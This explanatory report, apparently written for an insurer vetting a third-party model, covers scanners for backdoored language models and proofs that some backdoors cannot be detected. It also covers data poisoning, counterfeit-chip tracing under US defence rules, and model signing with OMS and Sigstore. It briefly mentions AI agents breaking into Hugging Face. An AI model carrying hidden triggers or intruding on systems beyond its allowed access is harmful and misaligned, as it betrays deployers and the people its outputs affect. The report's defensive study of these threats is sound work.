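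For the third term, the scanner calculates the log probability that the model gives its normal answer to the same question when the candidate is in the prompt. A trigger makes that answer very unlikely, so the term becomes strongly negative.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the fixed reply (88 percent) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models in which a trigger led to insecure code. For this test, the fourth step counted security flaws instead of comparing answers, and the scanner reported a backdoor if a candidate more than doubled the share of flawed code. On twelve tampered Llama models with the fixed reply, the scanner's detection rate was 83 percent, compared with 77 percent for BAIT and 42 percent for ICLScan, another recent method. ICLScan also requires the user to specify which harmful behaviour to look for.

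Bullwinkel and colleagues planted 45 of the 47 backdoors themselves, so the detection rate mostly measures how well the scanner finds two kinds of backdoor. The false-alarm result is also weaker than it looks, because a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 1 in 18 chance of making no errors on 13 clean models.

The scanner's first step may fail when the trigger is a topic instead of a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a model with a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. The model wrote freely 512 times. Only one output had anything to do with the backdoor, and that output would not have triggered it. This tested the idea behind the first step, not the whole scanner. Microsoft says the scanner works best on fixed replies and advises against treating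 it as a "silver bullet".

*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) includes a first trial of another scanner on three tampered and five clean models. The scanner labelled clean models suspicious because they also contained anomalies.

Internal activity is much more informative once the inspector knows the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used features inside the model to distinguish prompts with a trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. However, the features that detected the trigger did not always control the behaviour, so switching them off might leave the backdoor working. Qin, Hua and colleagues instead assumed that the inspector knows the harmful action, and searched the model's internals for the circumstances that cause it. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. A deployer examining a new model usually knows neither the trigger nor the action.

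### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors are beyond any practical test. Their proof concerns classifiers that sort inputs into two classes, 1 and −1. An honest trainer produces a classifier *h*. A dishonest trainer produces *h̃* together with a secret key. Anyone with the key can take an input *x* and find a nearly identical input *x*′ for which

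*h̃*(*x*′) = −*h̃*(*x*)

In the bank's case, this turns a refusal into an approval. The backdoor is undetectable if no program with a realistic running time can tell *h̃* from *h* noticeably better than guessing.

The proof's scope depends on what the inspector can see. If the inspector can only send inputs and see the outputs, a dishonest trainer can hide such a backdoor in any classifier, provided that secure digital signatures exist. Finding a single input on which *h* and *h̃* differ would be as hard as forging a signature. If the inspector also has the weights and the training data, the proof covers only certain simple networks and assumes that some well-studied mathematical problems are hard, such as finding a hidden group of nodes in a large random graph.

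The insurer has the weights of a large language model, and the proof does not cover such models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that the proof requires a single-layer network whose weights come from a known random distribution, and that nobody has a formula for how a trained model's weights are distributed.

Researchers have since tried to close this gap. One construction from 2024 extends to language models, but it depends on a method of scrambling programs that is still impractical. According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), the construction also requires honest models to contain scrambled programs, which ordinary models don't. That paper studies a stronger guarantee that would hold even against an inspector with unlimited computing power. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) reports backdoors in modern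 networks that existing methods of weight inspection failed to find. There is still no full proof for such networks.

In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considered an attacker who teaches a model a trigger rule only through the labels on training examples. Kaneko proved that a defender with as many comparable examples as the attacker needs can run the same training and get a model that recognises triggers equally well. A rule that is too hard for the defender to learn this way is therefore also too hard for the attacker to install. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, Kaneko found no working backdoor that the defender could not reconstruct.

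The defender still has to get the 1,000 examples. A company that has already been attacked might have some, but the insurer has none. The proof is about working out a trigger rule, not discovering that a backdoor exists, and it doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights directly.

A fine-tuner could try to stop poisoning earlier by screening the training data, but screening can miss harmful data. In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. In November, Clarke and colleagues reported in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* that poisoned data with little effect of its own can create a backdoor in small models when combined with clean data. Checking each dataset separately would miss that kind of harm.

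Goldwasser and colleagues suggest looking for ways to make backdoors harmless without finding them. The bank could add small random changes to each application before the model processes it, which might destroy a signal hidden in the last digits. This works only if the bank knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are. Briefly training the model further is less promising, because the backdoors built on digital signatures can survive it.

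### Why most alarms can be false

Even if a scanner has a high detection rate, most of its alarms can be false when tampering is rare. Nobody knows how many public models have backdoors, but if 1 in 10,000 did, a hosting site with a million models would have 100 tampered ones. A scanner that catches 95 percent of tampered models and wrongly flags 1 percent of clean ones would flag 95 of those 100, along with 9,999 of the 999,900 clean models. Only about 1 percent of its 10,094 alarms would be correct.

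In general, if *p* is the share of tampered models, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of correct alarms is

*dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

The table keeps detection at 95 percent and varies the other two numbers.

| Share of models with tampering | 1% false alarms | 0.1% false alarms | 0.01% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 9% | 49% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% | 91% | 99% |

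For a site that scans everything, reducing false alarms matters far more than raising detection. Even if the scanner in the example detected every tampered model, a 1 percent false-alarm rate would mean that only about 1 percent of its alarms were correct. But confirming a low false-alarm rate requires testing many clean models. Bullwinkel and colleagues used 13, while showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 percent takes 299 without a single alarm, and showing that it is below 0.01 percent takes about 30,000.

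The insurer is in a better position than the hosting site because it has only one model to investigate. If the model comes from an unknown account with no history, the insurer might reasonably start by assuming a 1 in 100 chance of tampering, and then an alarm is about as likely to be right as wrong. Microsoft's scanner also returns the suspected trigger, which an analyst can test. If the trigger makes the model leak customer data, the insurer should reject the model whether or not someone planted the behaviour.

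### What a passed test is worth

With the same numbers, including 95 percent detection, a scan that finds nothing lowers the probability of tampering from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 198,000. If the attacker has used a kind of backdoor that the scanner cannot detect, the probability stays at about 1 in 10,000. The insurer doesn't know which case applies.

A passed electrical test is similarly weak evidence about a chip, but chip buyers have the coverage scores of AS6171. Model inspectors have no agreed list of defects to test for or agreed measure of coverage. A detection rate for models describes the backdoors that a particular group of researchers planted and may not hold for others. Reese and colleagues found that detectors were very sensitive to how the tampered models were trained, including details such as the learning rate. If a supplier offers a clean scan as evidence, the insurer should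 ask which kinds of backdoor the scanner has caught in tests and how many clean models it has wrongly flagged.

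## Tracing electronic parts to their maker

A buyer can refuse to buy parts of unknown history instead of testing them. The US Missile Defense Agency adopted that policy in June 2009. Its director, Patrick O'Reilly, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the agency had found about 1,300 counterfeit parts on seven occasions since 2006. Every one came from a distributor that the manufacturer had not authorised. In the largest case, the agency replaced almost 800 parts, at a cost of about $2.7 million, after a single chip failed a test.

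These figures probably exaggerate how much safer authorised sellers are, because the agency found some of the counterfeits by screening parts that it knew came from independent distributors. But its inspectors also visited 51 independent distributors and rated 61 percent of them a moderate or high risk after finding poor stock control and weak paper trails. In its *SIA Anti Counterfeiting Task Force Whitepaper* (2013), the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members profit from sales through authorised sources, calls those sources the only way to ensure that a chip is authentic.

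Buyers can't always follow this advice. Ralph DeNino of L-3 told the committee that military systems often stay in service for 25 to 40 years, while defence and civil aerospace account for less than 1.5 percent of chip sales. So chipmakers have little reason to keep making old parts for them. When authorised stock runs out, the remaining chips are with independent distributors.

### The memory chips in the cockpit displays

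The faulty memory in L-3's cockpit displays carried the markings of Samsung chips made in the 13th week of 2008. SMT Corp.'s *Component Inspection Analysis* (2010) covers two of these chips that L-3 had removed from circuit boards. Both failed the acetone test, and the package was 2.62 millimetres thick, above the data sheet's maximum of 2.25. The die inside had Samsung's logo and the year 1993. The year is only a hint of the chips' age, because a date on a die often refers to the design, and the laboratory gave both chips a pass on the die inspection.

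The Senate Armed Services Committee followed the chips for the C-27J, another transport aircraft with these displays, through four sales:

1. Hong Dark Electronic Trade, a company in Shenzhen, sold the chips to Global IC Trading Group, a distributor in California.
2. Global IC sold them to L-3 Display Systems, which built the displays.
3. L-3 Display Systems sold displays to the aircraft maker Alenia Aeronautica.
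4. Alenia supplied another L-3 division, L-3 Integrated Systems, which was the Air Force's prime contractor.

At the hearing, the committee did not name anyone who owned the chips before Hong Dark. Because the chips were recycled, their history was presumably already missing when Global IC bought them, and later buyers could not have restored it by keeping better records.

The later buyers knew whom they had bought from and sold to, but were slow to use that knowledge. L-3 Display Systems told Alenia about the suspect chips in December 2010. The Air Force did not hear about the chips in its C-27Js until September 2011, when two of the affected aircraft were already in Afghanistan. It heard so late because Alenia did not pass on the warning and L-3 had no procedure for one division to alert another.

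L-3 was also slow to ask what else Hong Dark had supplied. Global IC told L-3 in November 2010 that two counterfeit batches came from Hong Dark, but L-3 did not request a full list until 20 October 2011, and received it the next day. Hong Dark had sent nearly 30 shipments containing more than 28,000 parts for L-3. According to IndustryWeek's *Senate Report Reveals Extent of Chinese Counterfeit Parts in Defense Industry*, the Air Force put Hong Dark's total for the defence supply chain at about 84,000 suspect parts. The Air Force suspended the company in January 2012, according to ChinaFile's *China Top Source Counterfeit US Military Electronics*.

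A distributor partway along the chain can also sell a used or rejected part as new. The committee traced suspect transistors in a Navy helicopter's night-vision system from Shenzhen through distributors in Britain and California to Thomson Broadcast in Massachusetts. Thomson had sent them to a recycler as electronic scrap, in a 72-pound mix of surplus stock. The recycler was also a distributor, and it sold the transistors as new because their packaging looked original. A laboratory working for another potential customer later told the recycler that the parts were suspect, but the recycler did not warn the company that had already bought some.

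### What US defence rules require

In response to the inquiry, Congress passed a law in December 2011 that pushed contractors towards traceable parts. The Defense Department added the law's requirements to its purchasing rules, the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS). Clause 252.246-7008, *Sources of Electronic Parts* (2023), sets the order in which a contractor must try different sources.

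| Situation | Where the contractor may buy | What the contractor must do |
|---|---|---|
| The part is in production or in authorised stock | The original manufacturer, its authorised suppliers, or suppliers that buy only from them | Use these sources first |
| The part is out of production and authorised sources have none in stock | A supplier that the contractor has approved | Vet the supplier by industry standards, take responsibility for authenticity and accept government review |
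| None of these sources has the part | Another source | Notify the government promptly in writing, test the part and share the results on request |

The duties in the last row also apply if a subcontractor refuses to accept the clause, or if the contractor can't confirm that a part is new and has not been mixed with used stock.

Unless the contractor is the part's maker or an authorised supplier, it must also have a way to track the part from the original manufacturer to the government's acceptance of the product. If it can't do this, it must inspect, test and authenticate the part. Parts without a traceable history are therefore still allowed, subject to checks that a clever counterfeit might pass.

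In an earlier version of the rules, suppliers in the second row were "trusted suppliers". In 2016 the Department of Defense changed the term to "contractor-approved supplier", which more accurately conveys that the contractor does the vetting. Government reviewers generally check the contractor's choice later, when they review its purchasing practices.

Clause 252.246-7007, *Contractor Counterfeit Electronic Part Detection and Avoidance System* (2023), requires contractors subject to federal cost accounting standards to run a system for detecting counterfeit parts. They must report suspect parts to the government's contracting officer and to GIDEP, a database that government and industry share. They may not return a suspect part to the seller unless it turns out to be authentic, because the seller could sell it to someone else.

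Contractors have to pass the requirements down to their subcontractors. Crowell & Moring's *Department of Defense Final Rule on Counterfeit Electronic Parts* explains that these subcontractors include small businesses and sellers of ordinary commercial products. However, contracting officers leave the detection-system clause out of contracts reserved for small businesses.

#### Who pays for replacement

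The ten-year-old contract behind the Missile Defense Agency's $2.7 million repair had no clause requiring the contractor to pay. The 2011 law made contractors responsible for such costs, and Congress added exceptions in later defence acts. Under the resulting cost rule, DFARS 231.205-71, a contractor can charge the government for replacing a counterfeit part only if it has a government-approved detection system, followed the sourcing clause or received the part from the government, and reported the counterfeit within 60 days of discovering it. If the part came from government stock, the government also replaces it for free.

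This gives a careful contractor a good reason to keep records and report what it finds. A contractor that broke the sourcing rules has less reason to look, because it must pay for whatever it finds.

#### Reporting and current changes

Since December 2019, a government-wide rule has extended reporting to GIDEP beyond defence contracts. Inside Government Contracts' *New FAR Rule Expands Counterfeit Reporting Obligations* (2019) notes that the rule does not require contractors to set up a detection system. The rule also exempts some cases from reporting, such as those under criminal investigation or where the contractor has confirmed that the supplier sold the item to nobody else.

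The defence rules survived a broad rewrite of US procurement regulations. The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 46*, in force since 1 February 2026, keeps both clauses. (The Defense Department now uses the name Department of War.)

A separate proposal, DFARS Case 2022-D011, concerns the origin of printed circuit boards rather than counterfeit chips. It would implement a ban on certain boards from China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. The ban takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *At Long Last, DoW Signals Rule Implementing PCB Prohibition and Commercial Exemptions* (2026), but in July 2026 the department was still asking industry how the rule should work. Contractors seeking a waiver would have to provide detailed manufacturing logs and independent test reports. Redstone GCI's *DoD Seeks Feedback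 on 9 Areas in the PCB Acquisition Restrictions ANPR* (2026) adds that the government does not intend to rely on suppliers' attestations when considering waivers.

### AS5553 and AS6081

The sourcing clause requires contractors to use "established counterfeit prevention industry standards" but leaves the details to those standards. SAE's AS5553, which Raytheon and other defence companies helped develop in 2009, is for companies that build purchased parts into equipment. Companies following it write a plan for choosing suppliers, setting purchase terms, testing parts with gaps in their history, and isolating and reporting suspect ones.

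AS6081 applies the same idea to independent distributors. A distributor that follows it must keep whatever records it has of a part's earlier owners, tell the customer when the chain back to the manufacturer is incomplete, and carry out a minimum set of inspections. These requirements make it harder to pass off a part of unknown origin as traceable, but they do not restore the missing history. An auditor can check that the distributor has a procedure for recording earlier owners, but may not know whether every name in the records is true.

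### What a certificate of conformance proves

A certificate of conformance is a supplier's signed statement that goods meet their specification. In the US government's standard wording, the signer certifies that the supplies conform to the contract in all respects, including part number and quantity. The government can still reject defective goods within a reasonable time, and the supplier must then replace or repair them at its own expense. For parts whose failure could endanger an aircraft or ship, Department of War officials must get agreement from the head of the office responsible for the design before they authorise a certificate.

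A certificate of authenticity gives the buyer someone to hold responsible, but a distributor may know little about where the parts came from and can sign a false certificate in good faith. Raytheon requires its suppliers to certify in writing that their parts are authentic. Its vice president Vivek Kamath told the committee that this protection depends on the supplier having reliable information and being committed to avoiding counterfeits.

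A seller can also attach a genuine certificate to the wrong goods. The certificate usually identifies the goods by part number, quantity, date code and lot code, all of which a counterfeiter can print on other chips. A distributor that buys 1,000 authentic chips with a certificate could sell them, then send copies of the certificate with several thousand scrap chips marked with the same codes. Each customer would see a copy of a genuine certificate, and only someone who added up all the sales would notice that there were too many chips.

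A model's manifest avoids this problem because it identifies each file by its hash instead of by a printed code.

### Marking the part itself

Two US agencies tried to give chips an identity that was harder to transfer. In November 2012 the Defense Logistics Agency, which buys spare parts for the military, began requiring suppliers of microcircuits to mark them with plant DNA from Applied DNA Sciences. The company rearranges plant DNA into a customer-specific sequence and mixes it into ink. An inspector can swab the mark and have a laboratory test for that sequence.

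The DNA is hard to copy, but suppliers at first applied the mark themselves, so a convincing counterfeit sold by a distributor would receive a genuine mark. The mark could help an investigator trace a failed chip to whoever sold it to the agency, but not to its maker. Chipmakers objected to the requirement, and the agency offered to reimburse suppliers for the cost. By the end of 2014, the agency had moved the marking to its own test centre in Columbus, Ohio. This made the mark a better record that a chip had passed through the centre, though it still couldn't reliably show who had owned the chip before then.

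DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started a more ambitious programme called SHIELD in 2014. It aimed to put a chiplet, a tiny separate chip measuring 0.1 by 0.1 millimetres, inside the package of an ordinary chip for less than one cent each. The check was meant to work as follows:

1. An inspector holds a probe close to the package. The probe powers the chiplet and reads its serial number.
2. A server sends the chiplet a random number.
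3. The chiplet encrypts the number with a secret key and returns the result.
4. The server, which knows the key for that serial number, checks the answer.

Because the number is different each time, a counterfeiter can't copy an old answer. Sensors on the chiplet would also reveal whether someone had exposed it to light or heat, and DARPA wanted it to break if anyone tried to move it to another package.

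The design addressed the weakness of paper certificates, but it depended on chipmakers installing the chiplet and someone running the server for as long as the parts remained in use. It could not help verify chips already in circulation, including the obsolete ones that military buyers struggle to find. The programme has ended, and ordinary chips still come without such a chiplet.

### When tracing worked

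For now, buyers mostly depend on records and on asking the manufacturer. Asking the manufacturer exposed another counterfeit in L-3's displays, a chip marked as made by Lattice. L-3 had bought the chips from a distributor on its approved list, with a test report identifying them as authentic. Before assembly, L-3 sent them to a shop to have their pins coated with fresh solder. The shop had trouble with them and proposed a different method, so L-3 asked the manufacturer about the part and learned that it was counterfeit.

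L-3 notified Alenia in February 2010, and by May replacements were in place on the Air Force's aircraft. The manufacturer was still in business and willing to answer, which buyers of old parts cannot count on. L-3 also knew which displays contained the chips, so it could act on the answer. But it lacked an unbroken chain back to the manufacturer, which would have kept the chips out of the displays. The approved distributor and the favourable test report had hidden that gap, and L-3 discovered it only because the solder caused trouble.

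## Signing model files and checking the signatures

L-3 learned that its Lattice chips were fake only by asking the manufacturer. A digital signature lets a deployer check whether each file in a model is genuine without contacting anyone.

### The OpenSSF Model Signing format

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released a standard format for model signatures in 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a single signature that can cover the weights, tokenizer, configuration files and datasets. The supplier carries out the first four steps below, and the deployer carries out the last two.

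1. The signing program computes a hash of every file.
2. It lists the file names and hashes in a manifest with a fixed layout, so that the same files always produce the same manifest.
3. It signs the manifest.
4. It saves the manifest, the signature and the information needed to check them in one small file, the signature bundle, which the supplier publishes beside the model.
5. The deployer's program checks the signature on the manifest against the signer it expects.
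6. It hashes its own copies of the files and compares the results with the manifest. A single mismatch fails the whole model.

If a supplier signs each file separately, someone could combine the weights from one release with the chat template from another, and every signature would still be valid. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends one manifest for the whole collection, partly to keep the files together. Hashing the files individually is still useful because a computer can process several at once, and a deployer that needs only one of the formats in a release can skip the others.

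The bundle is separate from the model, so suppliers don't have to change their file formats. It combines three existing standards. The manifest is an in-toto statement, a format for making claims about files. A DSSE envelope contains the manifest and its signature, and a Sigstore bundle wraps the envelope and adds the certificate or key information.

### Three files and three attacks

Suppose that a supplier releases a toy model with three files. Each contains a single letter, so readers can reproduce the hashes.

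| File | Content | SHA-256 hash begins |
|---|---|---|
| weights.safetensors | a | ca978112 |
| chat_template.jinja | b | 3e23e816 |
| config.json | c | 2e7d2c03 |

The supplier uses the account releases@claimsmodel.example to sign the manifest. An attacker then changes the one byte in the weights file from "a" to "d". The file's hash now begins 18ac3e73, so step 6 fails. If the attacker puts the new hash in the manifest, step 6 passes but step 5 fails, because the signature was made for the old manifest.

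If the supplier left the chat template out of the manifest, the attacker can replace it without affecting the signature or either of the two listed hashes. CoSAI's procedure should expose the unlisted template because it hashes the files on disk and compares each with its manifest entry. A program that checks only the listed files will accept the altered template.

In the third attack, someone registers claims-model.example, with a hyphen, and signs a bad model from an account there. The manifest is complete and the signature is genuine, but the signer's name is wrong, and the deployer will notice only if they know the right one. The OMS command for checking a Sigstore signature requires the user to enter the expected account and login provider. If the user copies these from the attacker's download page, the check will pass.

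| Attack | Signature on manifest | Hashes of listed files | No unlisted files | Expected signer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One byte changed in the weights | Pass | **Fail** | Pass | Pass |
| Template missing from manifest, then altered | Pass | Pass | **Fail** | Pass |
| Bad model signed under a look-alike name | Pass | Pass | Pass | **Fail** |

If the real supplier signs a bad model, all four checks pass.

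### Comparison with a certificate of conformance

Unlike a certificate of conformance, a model signature can't be moved to other goods, because it fits only files with exactly the listed hashes.

CoSAI notes that signing a model does not guarantee its performance, fairness or robustness. A supplier can also sign claims about the model, such as a benchmark score or a description of the training process, but the signature proves only who made the claim, not that it is true. CoSAI suggests that a deployer who discovers a false claim should trust that signer less in future, but this does not undo any harm the model has already caused, such as mishandled insurance claims.

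Checking a signature also doesn't show how many copies of a model exist, since every unauthorised copy passes the check. CoSAI lists protecting ownership among the benefits of signing, since an impostor can't put a supplier's valid signature on a different model. However, anyone with a stolen model can delete the supplier's signature and sign the same files as their own.

### Keys, certificates and Sigstore

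OMS leaves it to the supplier and deployer to decide how to link a key to a name.

The simplest option is a bare key. The supplier gives the deployer its public key by a trusted route, such as in their contract. This works without an internet connection or any outside organisation. But a bare key has no expiry date, and if someone steals the private key, the supplier has to tell every customer to stop trusting the public key.

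The second option is a certificate, which is a signed statement from a certificate authority that a public key belongs to a named organisation. A deployer that trusts the authority can accept keys from all the suppliers the authority has certified, without collecting each key separately. Large companies can run their own authority. OMS also allows self-signed certificates, but the supplier signs these with its own key, so the deployer still needs a trusted way to obtain them.

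Sigstore, an OpenSSF project, avoids long-lived signing keys. As Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes, the signing program first logs in to the account of a developer or of the automated system that trains the model. The login provider issues a token confirming the login. The program then creates a new key pair and sends the public key and the token to Sigstore's certificate authority. The authority returns a certificate that links the key to the account and lasts just long enough to sign one model. After signing, the program can delete the private key so that nobody can steal it later.

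The certificate has usually expired by the time anyone downloads the model, so the deployer needs evidence that the supplier signed the model while the certificate was valid. A transparency log provides this evidence.

### What a transparency log adds

Sigstore records each signature and certificate in a public log that allows additions but no changes. The supplier receives a proof that the entry is in the log and includes this proof in the bundle.

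The proof relies on a Merkle tree, a way of combining many hashes into one. Take a log with four entries, whose hashes are *h*₁ to *h*₄. The log operator hashes them in pairs and then hashes the two results together:

root = *H*(*H*(*h*₁, *h*₂), *H*(*h*₃, *h*₄))

To prove that the third entry is in the log, the operator supplies *h*₄ and *H*(*h*₁, *h*₂). The deployer already has the entry, so it can calculate *h*₃, then the root, and compare the result with the root the operator signed. Doubling the size of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for a log with a billion entries needs about 30 hashes, less than a kilobyte in total. If the operator altered an old entry, the root would no longer be consistent with earlier roots, and anyone who had saved one could show that the log had changed.

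An insider with access to the right account can still sign a model in the company's name, so Sigstore overstates what the log does when it presents it as a way to stop rogue insiders. Deployers who require a log entry will reject the signature unless it appears in the public log, where the company can discover the misuse if somebody there watches for entries under its name. If a supplier signs with a bare key and no log, a thief who has the key could sign a model for a single victim, and the supplier might never find out.

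### Who signs and who checks

NVIDIA is the clearest example of large-scale signing. According to CoSAI's guide, which NVIDIA staff helped edit, every model NVIDIA has published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025 has an OMS signature. The guide calls NGC the first major model hub to offer signed models at scale. However, most public models are hosted elsewhere, mainly on Hugging Face.

Sigstore designed its software so that Hugging Face, Kaggle and other hubs could check signatures when suppliers upload models and display the result on the model's page. CoSAI suggests that hubs reject uploads with invalid signatures or files missing from the manifest. CoSAI still expects deployers to check signatures themselves. They have good reason to, since AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

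Hubs could also sign unsigned models when they are uploaded, but such a signature would prove only that the files have not changed since then. It would resemble the plant DNA that the Defense Logistics Agency applied to chips at its own test centre.

Deployers have been slower than NVIDIA to adopt model signing. Kliukovkin (2026) writes in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* that enforcing signatures when a service downloads a model is still manual. Red Hat distributes a tool that can check OMS signatures before a service starts, but operators have to label the services it should cover. Nguyen and colleagues' search of public code also suggests that many developers don't check where a model came from.

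### Checking when the model loads

CoSAI recommends checking a model immediately after downloading it and again just before loading it. The second check catches changes made to the files while they were stored. Insiders sometimes interfere with models. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) cites the case of an intern who sabotaged internal models at ByteDance.

Many companies run large AI services on Kubernetes, software that starts and stops programs across a group of machines. When demand rises, Kubernetes starts another copy of the service, which often has to download the model's weights again, so a service may load the same model many times a day. Kliukovkin points out that Kubernetes operators can check the program's signature before it starts, but the service downloads the weights after that check. If someone has replaced the weights in storage, the service will run the replacement.

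Kliukovkin measured how much time it takes to add a hash check to the download.

| Method | 14 GB model | 140 GB model |
|---|---|---|
| Download without a check | 190.3 s | 2,220.4 s |
| Hash during the download | 190.4 s | 2,219.8 s |
| Hash after the download | 203.6 s | 3,406.8 s |

Hashing during the download added less than 0.1 percent to the time taken. Hashing the larger model afterwards added 53 percent, or almost 20 minutes, because the machine had only 32 GB of memory and had to read the whole model from disk again.

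The test used a disk limited to about 131 megabytes per second, which a processor can easily keep up with when hashing. On much faster storage the hashing might no longer be free. Kliukovkin also measured only the hashing. Checking the signature takes some additional time, which doesn't depend on the model's size but may include contacting Sigstore's servers. (Deployers whose machines have no internet access can use keys or ordinary certificates.)

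Kliukovkin has proposed building signature checks into KServe, a widely used program for running models on Kubernetes, but the proposal was still under review. In strict mode, the service would not start if the model's signature was wrong, missing or impossible to check. A missing signature has to count as a failure because anyone who can replace the model can also delete the signature beside it. This rule lets such an attacker stop the service from starting, which Kliukovkin accepts as the lesser harm. A second mode would only issue warnings, to give operators time to fix unsigned models.

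Another option is to package the model as a container image, the format Kubernetes uses for ordinary programs. Existing tools can then check the model before the service starts, although they need extra configuration. Kubernetes also keeps a copy of the image on the machine. In Kliukovkin's tests, starting another copy of a service with a 140 GB model took 11.7 seconds with the stored image, compared with about 41 minutes for a fresh download, but the first start took about twice as long as an ordinary download.

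#### Hashing on the graphics processor

Even a check just before loading leaves a gap in which someone could change the files. Under Kliukovkin's design, a model server that crashes and restarts may read the same files again without another check. Gan and Ghodsi's program, Sentry, narrows the gap by hashing the weights once they are in the memory of the graphics processor (GPU) that will run them.

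Ordinary SHA-256 processes a file in order, so it makes poor use of a GPU, which can do thousands of small calculations at once. Sentry splits the weights into 8,192-byte blocks, hashes them in parallel and combines the hashes in a Merkle tree. The tree's final hash differs from the file's ordinary SHA-256 hash, so the supplier has to sign the tree's hash for the comparison to work.

On an ordinary processor, hashing GPT2-XL, which has 1.6 billion weights, took up to 26 seconds depending on the hash function. Sentry's fastest design was 11 to 269 times faster across the models and hash functions tested, with the largest gain for SHA-3. The gain was smaller for SHA-256, which most manifests use, because many processors have special instructions for it. Sentry reached about 30 times the processor's speed on the main test GPU and 52 times on an A100, a data-centre GPU. Signing the result took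 about 9 milliseconds.

GPT2-XL is small by current standards, and estimates for larger models are rough. In *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, Spoczynski and Melara (2025) say that hashing a 100 GB model on an ordinary processor can take several minutes. They also estimate that hashing 10,000 models averaging 50 GB each would take 50 to 100 hours, which is only 36 to 72 seconds per 100 GB. Even several minutes is tolerable for an insurer that loads one model each morning, but the delay matters more for a cloud service that starts new copies all day.

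### Stolen keys and abandoned names

Anyone who steals a supplier's private key can sign any model in the supplier's name. Sigstore's short-lived keys protect against theft, but they make the signer's login account a more valuable target, because whoever takes it over can obtain new certificates. Short-lived keys would not have helped in the attack on SolarWinds, a US software company. The attackers inserted their code before SolarWinds signed its software, so they didn't need the key, although CoSAI cites the attack as an example of what a leaked key makes possible.

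To catch tampering before release, CoSAI advises suppliers to sign a model as early as possible, ideally at the end of training, and again at publication. If the two manifests list different hashes for the weights, someone changed the weights between signings. The change may be legitimate, but the supplier should be able to explain it.

A stranger can also take over the name of a closed Hugging Face account. A signature defeats this attack if the deployer accepts only the original signer's signature, since the stranger has the account name but not the signing key. A deployer that accepts any valid signature is not protected, because the stranger can sign with a different key.

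The signing account can also be abandoned. If a supplier signs with an e-mail address and later lets its web domain expire, a stranger could buy the domain, recreate the address and perhaps obtain Sigstore certificates for it. The new signature would appear in the transparency log, but if the supplier has closed down, nobody there would be watching for it. Gan and Ghodsi cite research that found a similar weakness in public datasets, where the buyer of an expired domain could replace the data hosted there. The insurer can protect itself by recording the hash of the release it approved and refusing any other release until someone has reviewed it. This also helps when a model's name on the hub starts pointing to a new version without notice.

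An attacker who controls the storage can replace the current model with an older one that the same supplier signed, perhaps one with a known safety flaw. The older model's signature and hashes will still pass. Kliukovkin's proposal would therefore also check the model's name and, where available, its version. How to tell whether that version is still current remains an open question.

### Signing only the weights

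Some suppliers sign the weights but not the accompanying files. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, tested how much an attacker could do with those files. They left the models unchanged and altered the scripts and settings that process the answers, making harmless additions such as a visible notice. In their main test of five models, the change took effect in 91 to 100 percent of cases when no defence was in place.

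When the signature covered the weights but not the altered files, the alteration still took effect in 75 to 82 percent of cases. Such a signature should have made no difference, so the drop probably reflects how the researchers processed and scored the outputs. Either way, a deployer could have checked the signature correctly and still run the altered service.

Arif and colleagues argue that signing the complete bundle blocks the attack, because any edited script or settings file would no longer match its signed hash. That holds if the deployer expects the original supplier's signature. But in their scenario the attacker re-uploads the whole package, and could sign it under a new name. The deployer therefore has to check that the manifest covers every file and that the right supplier signed it. If a fine-tuner or quantizer legitimately changes the weights, the original signature no longer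 matches, and the new supplier has to sign its own release.

### Signatures that have to last for years

The insurer may need to show in 2032 which model assessed a claim in 2026. By then, the mathematics behind the signature may no longer be secure. In their statement of 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said that the weaknesses they had found lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the affected standards remain unnamed, and that neither the companies nor the US government has said whether the attacks break the standards or only weaken them.

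Much of the speculation concerned RSA and elliptic curves, two families of methods that most current signatures depend on. Sigstore can sign with ECDSA, which uses elliptic curves. According to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026), the Financial Times reported that one common form of RSA is intact, but this does not establish whether elliptic curves are too.

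Hashes are probably safe. The NIST standards that the companies call unaffected include SLH-DSA, a signature method that depends entirely on hash functions and has versions that use SHA-256. A practical attack on SHA-256 would very likely have affected SLH-DSA too.

The insurer can therefore check a signature now and store the model's hash where outsiders can't change it, so that a later break in the signature method won't undo the check. If it first checks an old signature after a break, a forger could have created one that appears to date from 2026. A transparency log entry from before the break would help expose the forgery, but the log's operator also signs the log's records, perhaps with the same method. In that case, independent copies of the log's old roots would be better evidence.

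#### Post-quantum signatures

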